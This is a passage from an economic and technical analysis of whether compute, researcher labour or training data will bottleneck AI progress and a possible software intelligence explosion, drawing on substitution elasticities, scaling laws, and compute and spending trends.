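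Davidson also suggests that a low ceiling is still possible if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, which he defines here as experiments that use 1% of the compute of a frontier training run. Because training runs grew along with the supply of chips, he guesses that the number of such experiments a company could run fell slightly over the decade. Research labour grew perhaps a hundredfold, or tenfold after allowing for duplicated work and a falling average quality of recruits. With a ρ of −0.4, a tenfold rise in labour relative to experiments would raise the experiments' share from 50% to about 72%. The bottleneck would have tightened without stopping progress, and this tightening would explain why companies spend so much on compute. The history is therefore strong evidence against a low σ for raw compute but little evidence either way for large experiments.

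It also covers only one direction of change. Compute became abundant relative to labour, and an AI workforce would do the reverse. The CES function treats these cases alike, but they may differ. The commenter who made the historical argument suggests a function in which more compute always speeds up research, while labour multiplies that speed by an amount that eventually levels off:

```
speed of progress = f(compute) × g(labour),   where g has an upper limit
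```

Such a function fits a decade of growing compute and still limits what AI researchers could add. Oddly, it also implies that more labour eventually becomes worthless even if compute grows in step with it. The commenter finds this hard to believe, but Davidson finds it less strange, because at some point there may be no better way to design an experiment and nothing left to learn from smaller ones.

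### How fast could research possibly go?

Forethought also estimates ρ from the ceiling it implies. Davidson considers how much faster a company's algorithms could improve if it had trillions of superintelligent researchers but its compute stayed fixed. He finds a maximum below 10 times today's speed implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. With equal starting shares, ceilings of 10 and 30 times correspond to a ρ of about −0.3 and −0.2. He concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, above nearly all the economic estimates he had seen.

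Davidson then estimates a 10% to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He defines an explosion as a rise in effective training compute of at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year at today's pace, this would require research to average at least 10.5 times its current speed for the whole year. A maximum of 10 times, which Davidson considers implausibly low, would narrowly rule it out, so his forecast depends heavily on his judgement about the maximum speed.

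For given starting shares, the maximum speed and ρ determine each other, so the claim that the maximum must be above 10 is evidence that ρ is above −0.3 only if it has independent support. Davidson bases the claim on talking to AI researchers and thinking through what abundant labour could do, such as inventing better algorithms and getting more out of each experiment. This keeps the argument from being circular, but it still rests on guesses about a situation nobody has seen. He accepts that a sceptic could reasonably defend a low maximum.

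Davidson also points out that estimates of σ measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers may also become smarter. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. Smarter researchers could raise the ceiling if they learned more from each experiment, because a fixed number of chips would then do the work of a larger number. If they only thought of good experiments faster, the ceiling would not change.

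*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) uses a thought experiment about three companies to argue for a high maximum. Each company has the same total compute, measured in years of work by an Nvidia H100 chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
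| Their quality | all at today's median | a normal range | all among the world's best |
| Total compute | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times faster than people. The post's guess is that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar, so it should bring a similar gain. The post's best guess is a speed-up of about 20 times.

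But research could slow severely with less labour and still gain little from more. With a ρ of −0.4 and equal starting shares, cutting labour to a hundredth slows research by a factor of about 25, while multiplying it by a hundred speeds research up only fourfold. The post illustrates this objection with a wheat field that would suffer badly with a hundredth of its water but gain little from a hundred times as much. It argues in reply that today's balance is unlikely to be special, because compute for AI research has changed more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet without either input becoming useless. The thought experiment therefore depends on the historical argument and shares its weakness if large experiments are the scarce input.

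In the comments on Forethought's article, Davidson says that researchers today ask for more compute, which suggests that compute is already scarce. He reasons that nobody in a company of very slow thinkers would ask for more, because they could not keep their existing chips busy. But he doubts that extra compute would be completely useless to them. They could let computers search through model designs automatically, and evolution produced intelligence with hardly any thought.

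A commenter on the slow corporations post raises a different objection, that SlowCorp would do badly partly because today's research practices suit today's ratio of labour to compute. If AI research had always had so few hours of human work, it would have developed far more automated testing and training runs that finish in a day. SlowCorp's failure would then make labour seem more important than it is. This objection weakens the thought experiment, but it also illustrates the adaptation Jones describes.

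### Several routes to better AI

In a CES function with a negative ρ, the scarce input limits output, however abundant the other inputs are. Forethought suggests that AI research may offer several routes to progress, of which a company needs only one to work. The company might extrapolate from small experiments, design better experiments, improve the software that surrounds a model, or have models generate useful training data. Each route has its own ρ, and the company will end up taking the one that makes the best use of abundant labour.

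The logic is sound, but a minor route may take a long time to matter. Suppose that 99% of today's progress comes from a route with a ρ of −0.4 and 1% from a route with a ρ of zero, that their contributions add up, and that compute and labour have equal shares in both. If labour on each route grows a thousandfold while compute stays fixed, progress is about 5 times faster and the second route provides 6% of it. If labour grows a millionfold, progress is about 15 times faster and the second route provides nearly two thirds of it.

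A route around the scarce input also has to allow enough progress. Improving the software around an existing model might help a great deal at first and then stop producing gains, and a method that works without large experiments may still need one at the end to confirm the result. Forethought's argument works only if at least one route avoids both problems.

### When better algorithms stretch the compute

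The argument for a ceiling treats the number of chips as the fixed input. But when algorithmic efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. In the discussion of *Estimating the Substitutability between Compute and Cognitive Labor in AI Research* (2025), the blog version of Whitfill and Wu's study, a commenter adds this effect to their equation. With K as experimental compute and M as inference compute, it becomes

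```
dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(A × K, A × M)^λ
```

Doubling A now doubles both inputs, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ. The condition for an explosion is φ + λ > 1, even when the inputs are complements. In the original equation, an explosion with complementary inputs required φ > 1.

The two kinds of efficiency may improve at different rates, though. If the efficiency of experiments rises only as A^ε, with ε below one, experiments become the scarcer input. An explosion then requires φ + ελ > 1 when σ is below one. If φ is 0.8 and λ is 0.6, for example, ε must exceed one third.

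Whitfill and Wu accept the point for raw compute, but not for near-frontier experiments. Better algorithms also make the frontier training run more effective, which raises the frontier and leaves the number of near-frontier experiments unchanged. A company could avoid this by holding the capability of its test models constant, if it still learned something useful from experiments at that level.

Some models of research with constant compute use the Cobb-Douglas form instead. This makes it easy to follow how today's ideas affect tomorrow's research, but it fixes σ at one, so such a model cannot show whether compute will become a bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu put a CES function inside the growth equation, which makes it possible to study both questions.

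### When substitution runs out

Looking at research in more detail can also suggest a ceiling where the overall figures don't. A company's σ reflects both substitution between inputs within projects and switching between projects, and the balance of the two changes as one input becomes abundant.

For example, a laboratory has 100 researchers and 100 chips, and chooses between two kinds of project that are equally valuable. A theoretical project needs 9 researchers and 1 chip, and an experimental project needs 1 researcher and 9 chips. The laboratory can run ten of each. If it hires more people, it replaces experimental projects with theoretical ones:

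| Researchers | Chips | Theoretical projects | Experimental projects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 200 | 100 | 21.25 | 8.75 | 30 |
| 500 | 100 | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| 900 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 9,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Each extra researcher adds the same amount to the laboratory's output until there are 900, as if researchers and chips were perfect substitutes. After that, extra researchers add nothing. An economist who studied the laboratory as it grew from 100 researchers to 500 would see output rise fivefold, estimate an infinite σ and find no sign of the ceiling.

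Jones's model starts from equally rigid methods, but people in it keep discovering more extreme ones. In this example, the ceiling would rise if someone invented a project that needed 99 researchers and 1 chip and produced more than the theoretical project does. A trial that gave a laboratory two or even five times its usual staff could therefore show that it substitutes well by switching among the methods it already has, but not whether it would find new ones after exhausting those.

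## Is computing power the slowest input?

If a laboratory has no substitutes left for chips, its progress depends on how fast it can get more of them. So far it has got them very quickly. According to Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

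### How fast each input is growing

Chip sales add to the stock of chips already in use. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that this stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But the stock can't grow at a faster rate than sales for long, and Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts its latest yearly growth at 2.6-fold. Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year, so newer chips must have improved more at this work than their raw speed suggests.

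The table compares these rates with those of the other inputs. The figures for efficiency and staff are ones that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

| Input | Growth per year | In log points |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest training runs, since 2020 | 5-fold (range 4 to 6) | 1.61 |
| Capacity to run AI agents, latest year | 4.6-fold | 1.53 |
| All AI chips in use, since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 1.19 |
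| Algorithmic efficiency in the main phase of training | 3-fold | 1.10 |
| AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 0.92 |
| Staff at leading laboratories, 2023 to 2025 | 2- to 3-fold | 0.69 to 1.10 |

Staff are probably the slowest-growing input, followed closely by new chips. The growth figure for algorithmic efficiency is the least certain. For all of training, including the later stages that teach a model to reason and follow instructions, one estimate is 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold, and another is tenfold.

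Most of these gaps are too small to create a bottleneck soon. The gap between algorithmic efficiency and new chips is 0.18 log points a year, so even with a σ of 0.5, the odds of the chips' share would take about 13 years to rise tenfold. Automated research could change this abruptly. If AI labour grew a hundredfold in a year while chips grew 2.5-fold, the same rise would take about seven months.

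The trend in the top row of the table can't continue indefinitely. The largest training runs have grown fivefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips now grows about half as fast. If both rates hold, the largest run's share of the world's AI compute will roughly double every year. A developer that now uses 10% of its research compute for final training runs could double that share three or four times before it had nothing left for experiments. After that, its training runs could grow only as fast as its total compute.

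### What could slow compute down

Money may run short first. In the third quarter of 2026, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion. Its spending has been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If Anthropic's spending kept quadrupling, its yearly bill would rise from about $40 billion to more than $2.5 trillion in three years, or roughly 8% of today's American economy. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, which build most of the data centres, was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building at the same pace.

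Electricity and land are scarce too. AI computing already uses tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Customers also compete with researchers for chips. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Sevilla estimates that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, so a company loses more in sales for each chip it reserves for research.

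Which input grows slowest depends on what causes the slowdown. Suppose investors lose confidence and AI companies' budgets stop growing. Chips would still improve. If they followed Moore's law and doubled in power every two years, a constant budget would buy about 40% more compute each year, but no more researchers. Human labour would then be scarcer than compute, unless AI could replace it. A shortage of chips or electricity would have the opposite effect, since companies could keep hiring while their compute stagnated.

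### Compute for experiments

Most research compute goes to experiments. Experiments used an estimated 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, according to a 2025 analysis by You that counts as experimental any training that did not directly shape a released model. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios from Denain and Wu (2026) for Chinese companies, and from another study for OLMo 3, a family of open models. If OpenAI divides its compute efficiently, 1% more compute for experiments is worth about nine times as much to it as 1% more for final training runs.

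How scarce experiments are depends on how large they have to be. Suppose that a laboratory's experimental compute grows 2.6-fold a year, in line with the world's stock of chips:

| Size of a useful experiment | Yearly change in the number the laboratory can run |
|---|---|
| A fixed fraction of a frontier training run, which grows 5-fold | falls by 48% |
| A fixed amount of compute | grows 2.6-fold |
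| A fixed level of capability, while efficiency grows 3-fold | grows 7.8-fold |

In the first row, experiments are easily the slowest input, because their number is falling. This is also the case in which Whitfill and Wu's estimates suggest that researchers can't replace experiments. To keep the number constant, researchers would have to roughly halve the size of experiments every year, relative to the largest models, and still learn as much from each one. After five years, experiments would be about 26 times smaller, relative to the largest models, than they are now.

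However, the number of near-frontier experiments shrinks only because companies keep making their training runs larger. If the supply of chips stopped growing, training runs would eventually stop growing too, and the number of experiments would level off. In a software intelligence explosion, physical compute is constant by definition, so these experiments would be a fixed input, which would still impose a ceiling if nothing could replace it.

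Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence on this point mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at much larger scales, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models and could get better at this with more research. The third row, where better algorithms get more out of the same chips, is the most favourable case for a software explosion.

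Compute for running AI systems that do research looks less scarce. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI reaches expert level and if it costs about as much to run as today's AI. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

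Extra agents may not achieve much, though. In a July 2026 test that Cunningham and colleagues describe, METR had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' result comes from a single run, and later agents may keep improving for longer. But if the pattern is general, today's agents would gain little from more inference compute on this kind of task.

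### Algorithms that need scale

Training compute could hold back progress even if experiments don't, because some algorithms only help in large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) set out to explain an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They replaced components of a small modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with older versions and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy.

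Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching to the Transformer, gives 21.7-fold, but all the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold gain because some of them solve the same problems. Including other studies' estimates for three improvements that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test brings the total to about 76-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year over eleven years.

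In the next experiments, Gundlach and colleagues varied the scale, comparing Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters against LSTMs, the networks researchers commonly used for language before 2017. To reach a low standard of accuracy, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, and to reach a higher one it needed 29 times as much. By contrast, a Transformer without the main improvements since 2017 fell behind by a roughly constant factor across sizes.

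Extrapolating these curves to the training runs of 2023, which used about 10²² operations, gives a very different total:

| Change | Estimated gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold |
| All changes that work equally well at any scale | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The second row is the switch from a 2020 rule by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, which put too much of any extra compute into larger models, to the Chinchilla rule, which increases model size and data equally. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total in log terms. The remaining gap to 22,000 is about 6.5-fold, and some of it may not exist. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that the original estimate is about ten times too high, because newer algorithms tended to appear in models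 that also used more compute.

When an algorithm's advantage depends on scale, efficiency can appear to improve every year even if nobody discovers anything. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of identical modern Transformers, trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to an ordinary modern Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues assume that training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, so the advantage over the LSTM rises roughly as the 0.35th power of compute, slightly more than doubling with every tenfold increase. If compute stopped growing, this part of algorithmic progress would stop at once.

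The extrapolation is long, since the largest experimental models had 29 million parameters and the 2023 runs used about a million times as much compute as the smallest runs in the fitted curves. Gundlach and colleagues also found little research on the best way to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. When they varied the difference between the slopes by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total, but the size of that total is much less certain than the direction of the effect.

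A separate experiment supports the small-scale results for model design but suggests that they omit a larger gain from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models that combined public designs and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. At that scale, better designs made training 3.7 times more efficient, while better data made it 12 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 1.9-fold a year with no increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, but their survey of other work suggested a gain of about threefold from it.

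### When better algorithms stop helping

In Cunningham and colleagues' extreme example, capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of T and A. While A is below T, capability grows at the sum of the growth rates of T and A. Once A overtakes T, capability equals T² and grows at twice the rate of training compute, however fast the algorithms improve.

Suppose T is ten times A at the start:

| Training compute per year | Algorithmic efficiency per year | Growth of capability at first, in log points | Years until A overtakes T | Growth afterwards |
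|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 2.71 | never | – |
| 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 1.50 | 3.3 | 0.81 |
| 1.5-fold | 10-fold | 2.71 | 1.2 | 0.81 |
| constant | 3-fold | 1.10 | 2.1 | 0 |
| constant | 10-fold | 2.30 | 1.0 | 0 |

At today's growth rates (first row), the limit never appears because compute stays ahead of the algorithms. A developer could watch this trend for decades and see no sign that its algorithms depend on compute. If compute growth then slowed to 1.5-fold a year, progress would first slow moderately and later slow again. Automating research (third row) would restore the original pace for little more than a year. If compute stayed constant, capability would rise tenfold and then stop, and faster algorithmic progress would only make it stop sooner.

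The evidence supports a weaker version of this claim. In the experiments at small, fixed scales, algorithms still improved, but more slowly than at the frontier. Nobody has shown that progress at a given scale stops.

Cunningham and colleagues also answer their own example by suggesting that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale *because* compute was growing. Researchers had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed amount of compute, and they could not have tested methods that needed far more compute than anyone had. If compute stopped growing, they could focus on small training runs, as many academic laboratories already do.

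The compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, or about 2.5-fold a year, which supports this reply. Larger training runs can't explain the fall, because the level of capability is fixed and now very modest. But GPT-2 is a well-known target, and researchers may have tuned their methods to reach it in ways that would not help elsewhere. The figure is also weak evidence of how much frontier capability could improve if training runs stayed the same size.

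Scale-dependent algorithms also affect forecasts, because forecasters estimate the return to research from past algorithmic progress. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) argues that the resulting error is probably small. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ to match the new model, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain. But if the company had used the new algorithms with only 10²⁵ operations, the old ones would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, so the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

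In log terms, 2.5-fold is about a quarter less than 3.3-fold, and the estimated return to research falls by the same proportion. An estimate slightly above one, the threshold for an explosion, could therefore fall below it. For example, 1.2 would become 0.9. Davidson's argument is stronger if companies measure progress every few months, as he thinks they do, because training runs then grow little between measurements and most of the error disappears. Better measurement still can't show whether researchers would have found the same algorithms without ever larger training runs to test them on.

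### What a slowdown would do to time horizons

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* turns the dependence on compute into dates. In its model, METR's time horizon depends on effective compute, and only experimental compute improves algorithms. If experiments and training runs keep a constant share of total research compute, then

```
growth of time horizon = e × (1 + r) × growth of research compute
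```

where e is the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1% more effective compute, and r is the return to research. The paper uses an e of 0.454 and an r of 0.95, which makes the multiplier about 0.89. Slower compute growth therefore counts twice, because it slows the growth of training runs and the improvement of algorithms. If compute growth halves, so does the growth of the time horizon.

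The forecast requires e to stay constant as models grow. To check this, the paper compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. A single value of e explained 91% of the variation within families, and 95% after a correction for models trained on too little data for their size. The largest models had slightly shorter time horizons than the pattern predicts.

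The paper projected future compute from OpenAI's spending projections, which imply that compute growth slows from about 2028. AI with a time horizon of one month would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If the AI must succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, the delay grows from four years to seven. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. Results from the largest models hint that e falls as models grow. If it does, the delay to a one-week time horizon rises from two years to seven.

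Leaving out researchers makes compute look more important than it may be. In an appendix, the paper adds human labour in Cobb-Douglas form and finds that, if staff grows 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would reduce the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. With staff growing 2.4-fold and compute 2.5-fold, the same formula gives a reduction of only about a third. The model also assumes that a software intelligence explosion won't happen, so its delays are what we should expect if AI researchers can't make up for missing compute, but they don't help to establish whether that is true.

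Recent progress fits the model poorly. The paper extrapolated a doubling time of seven months, but METR's January 2026 data give 131 days for the period since 2023. Under strict proportionality, compute growth would have had to rise by about 60%, but the figures for the largest training runs show no such rise. Perhaps algorithms improved faster than experimental compute alone would predict, or developers found better uses for the compute they had.

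### Capable models from modest training runs

New figures from Anthropic suggest that algorithms contributed more to the recent growth in model capabilities than outsiders had assumed. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated this growth. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in July 2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about five times that number.

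If outsiders overestimated the training compute of Claude models, they also underestimated the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms. Suppose an analyst thought that a model used five times as much compute as it really did, and inferred that efficiency had tripled every year for two years. Efficiency would actually have grown about 6.7-fold a year. Estimates of how fast frontier training runs have grown may be too high for the same reason. If they are, near-frontier experiments would also be less scarce than in the table above.

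The figures have limits. The statement covers only *most* models, and a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that Anthropic's largest may have used more. When a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, its own training run accounts for only part of the computing power needed to make it. A run of 10²⁶ operations is also thousands of times larger than the 2023 runs that Gundlach and colleagues considered, so algorithms that depend on scale would have had plenty of it.

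A training run of this size isn't close to any physical limit. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million. That is less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The largest data centre known in July, equivalent to about 700,000 H100s, could finish the run in about four days. Evidently, Anthropic could have trained much larger models but had better uses for the chips, such as serving customers and running experiments.

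Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, thinks progress could speed up as AI takes over more algorithmic research, even if training runs hardly grow, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). His view supports the case for a software explosion, but both he and Kaplan still regard compute as essential to research, and Kaplan thinks it may be the most important resource.

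These views are compatible, because better algorithms come partly from experiments. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at about 90 times that rate by the third quarter of 2026. Its algorithms improved while the compute its researchers could use to test them grew rapidly. The small final training runs are good evidence that *training* compute has not been the main constraint on Anthropic's models, but they don't show how fast its algorithms would have improved if *experimental* compute had stayed at the 2023 level.

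## Is data the slowest input?

Developers train AI on three kinds of data, whose supplies grow at different speeds. Public text written by people grows by at most about 10% a year. The supply of expert-made examples and graded tasks depends on how many hours of work developers pay for. Data that AI systems generate, or collect while people use them, could in principle grow as fast as computing power or sales. Human text is easily the slowest-growing input to AI capability. Whether it limits capability depends on how much of it is left and how well other data can replace it.

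### How a fixed stock of text limits a model

In the Chinchilla formula, L = L₀ + a/N^α + b/D^β, a larger model reduces the parameter term, a/N^α, but not the data term, b/D^β. With a fixed stock of text, the loss cannot fall below L₀ + b/D^β, however large the model is.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. They reconstructed most of the data from a published chart and obtained

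```
L = 1.8172 + 482/N^0.3478 + 2085/D^0.3658
```

Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens, about the size of the largest training sets in 2024. The data term is then 0.037 and the floor is 1.854. The compute-optimal model for this much data has about 600 billion parameters and a loss of 1.892. The table shows what more compute achieves when only the model can grow and when the data can grow too.

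| Training compute | Loss with 10 trillion tokens | Loss if data grows too | Tokens needed if data grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| today's | 1.892 | 1.892 | 10 trillion |
| 10 times | 1.871 | 1.867 | 31 trillion |
| 100 times | 1.862 | 1.850 | 94 trillion |
| 1,000 times | 1.857 | 1.839 | 290 trillion |
| unlimited | 1.854 | 1.817 | unlimited |

The data shortage hardly matters at first. But with 100 times the compute, a developer whose data can grow reaches a loss that a developer with fixed data could not reach with any amount of compute.

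The height of the floor is uncertain. The original Chinchilla constants give a data term of 0.081 for the same 10 trillion tokens, and a refit in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) gives 0.015. All three fits use results from the same experiments, which went up to only 500 billion tokens. The formula may also be wrong. *Skaling* (2026) tested an alternative that links the effects of model size and data, and it predicted larger training runs better in most of the paper's comparisons.

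### How much human text is left?

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, later updated) that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. They assumed that 10% to 40% of it is good enough to train on and that training on it repeatedly could increase its effective size up to fivefold, which gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens. Training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year, so they projected that developers would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028.

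The date the text runs out depends on how developers divide their compute between model size and data. Many *overtrain*, using a smaller model and more data than the formula recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. Epoch AI calculated that fivefold overtraining would exhaust the stock by 2027, and hundredfold overtraining by 2025. Patel and Han write that today's frontier models are up to 100 times overtrained, which would suggest that the text has already run out.

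But the projection also assumed that training runs would keep growing quickly. Kaplan puts most of the 2026 Claude models below 10²⁶ operations, which allows a rough check. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and the recommended ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would use about 18 trillion tokens. Overtraining at ten times that ratio would use 58 trillion, and at a hundred times, 183 trillion. All three are below 300 trillion, so models of this size need not have exhausted the web.

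Kasy (January 2026) disagrees and thinks data is already the binding constraint on language models. That may be true of particular subjects even if it isn't true overall. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists mathematics, medicine, high-quality code and languages other than English as areas where text is especially scarce. It also notes that web data grows roughly linearly. If the web adds the same amount of text every year, its percentage growth keeps falling, and so does any growth ceiling set by human text.

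Once the stock of data runs out, the effect could build quickly. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year and all the extra compute went into larger models, the ratio of data's share to the remaining share would rise tenfold about every four years.

### Getting more out of the same text

A developer who is short of text can train on it several times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted a scaling law for this, in which each pass over the data is worth less than the one before:

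```
effective data = U × (1 + R × (1 − e^(−(E − 1)/R)))
```

U is the amount of unique text, E is the number of passes, and R measures how slowly repetition loses its value. If R is 4, four passes are worth 3.1 times the original text and ten passes 4.6 times. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) points out that even infinite compute cannot raise the total above (1 + R) times the unique text, which is five times here. Reaching that limit would lower the floor in the earlier example from 1.854 to 1.838. The limit may be different for diffusion models, which fill in a whole passage gradually instead of writing it one token at a time. The same paper found that they do better when data is scarce.

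Other methods reduce the need for data further. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examined how well a developer could do with fixed data and no limit on compute. The best recipe combined repetition with larger models, stronger safeguards against memorising the data, and ensembles (several models whose predictions are averaged). The baseline needed 5.17 times as much data to match it. A single small model trained to imitate the ensemble kept 83% of its benefit, so most of the gain is available without running a huge model in everyday use.

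The experiments used 200 million tokens, one 50,000th of the 10 trillion in the example, although the paper's scaling laws predict a similar gain with more data. A fivefold gain replaces less than two years of growth when training sets grow 2.4-fold a year. Researchers would have to keep finding such gains to offset a fixed stock of data for longer.

Filtering, often counted among these methods, mainly saves compute. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* cites a roughly eightfold gain per token from selecting educational web pages. If a filter makes each remaining token eight times as useful but discards nine tenths of the text, the total supply of useful data is slightly smaller than before. Rewriting text is more promising because it can keep all the text. The same post cites a project where systematically rephrasing web documents made training 7.7 times faster, though faster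 training doesn't necessarily mean a lower floor.

### Better algorithms or better data?

Forecasters usually count any improvement that compute can't explain as algorithmic progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that most of this improvement comes from better training data. Qwen3, a Chinese model family, has nearly the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes this almost entirely to larger datasets that match the tasks people test, including large amounts of synthetic mathematics and code.

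Millidge offered little systematic evidence but proposed testing the claim by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han's experiment is close to that test and supports the claim at small scale, with a 12-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from model design. The two gains overlap, however. Their product would be about 44-fold, but Patel and Han measured a combined gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. They also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well.

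*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) seems to reach a different conclusion. The study fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, assuming that algorithmic progress multiplies the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data by fixed factors each year. Its central estimates imply that this progress alone increased effective data about 2.5-fold a year, but effective parameters by only 6% a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite the study to argue that data will not become a bottleneck, because better algorithms keep increasing the effective amount of data.

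That conclusion is stronger than the estimates allow. Neither growth rate is statistically distinguishable from zero, because the evidence shows fairly clearly how fast total efficiency rose but not how to divide the rise between parameters and data. Ho and colleagues also say that their method cannot separate better data from better use of data, so their "data efficiency" could be what Millidge describes. In image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found the opposite pattern, in which most innovations saved compute and not data.

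The growth ceiling depends heavily on where gains in data efficiency come from. If algorithms learn 2.5 times as much from each token every year, effective data grows by about 0.9 log points a year without any new text. Sales of new chips grow about as fast, so human text would not be the slowest input. If the gains come from choosing better parts of a fixed stock, they must end once the best selection has been found. If they come from new data written for particular tasks, progress can continue only as fast as people or machines can produce more of it.

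Better data probably explains much but not all of the recent progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that data and scale-dependent algorithms are both important, but that each probably doesn't fully explain the measured gains. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, is more sceptical about algorithms and isn't sure that models have become much better at learning from limited data in recent years. If that scepticism is right, the favourable case for the ceiling is the least likely of the three cases.

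### Experts and graded tasks

Much recent progress has come from *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns good grades. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from this later stage of training. This stage needs little new web text, but it does need tasks, a way to grade them, and often examples of good work.

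According to Millidge, developers pay doctors and scientists to write questions with worked answers, and commission *environments*, practice settings such as a replica of Amazon's website or a computer with a file system. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, each had revenue of around $1 billion in 2025. Millidge guesses that spending on such data could be growing three- to fourfold a year, as compute spending is.

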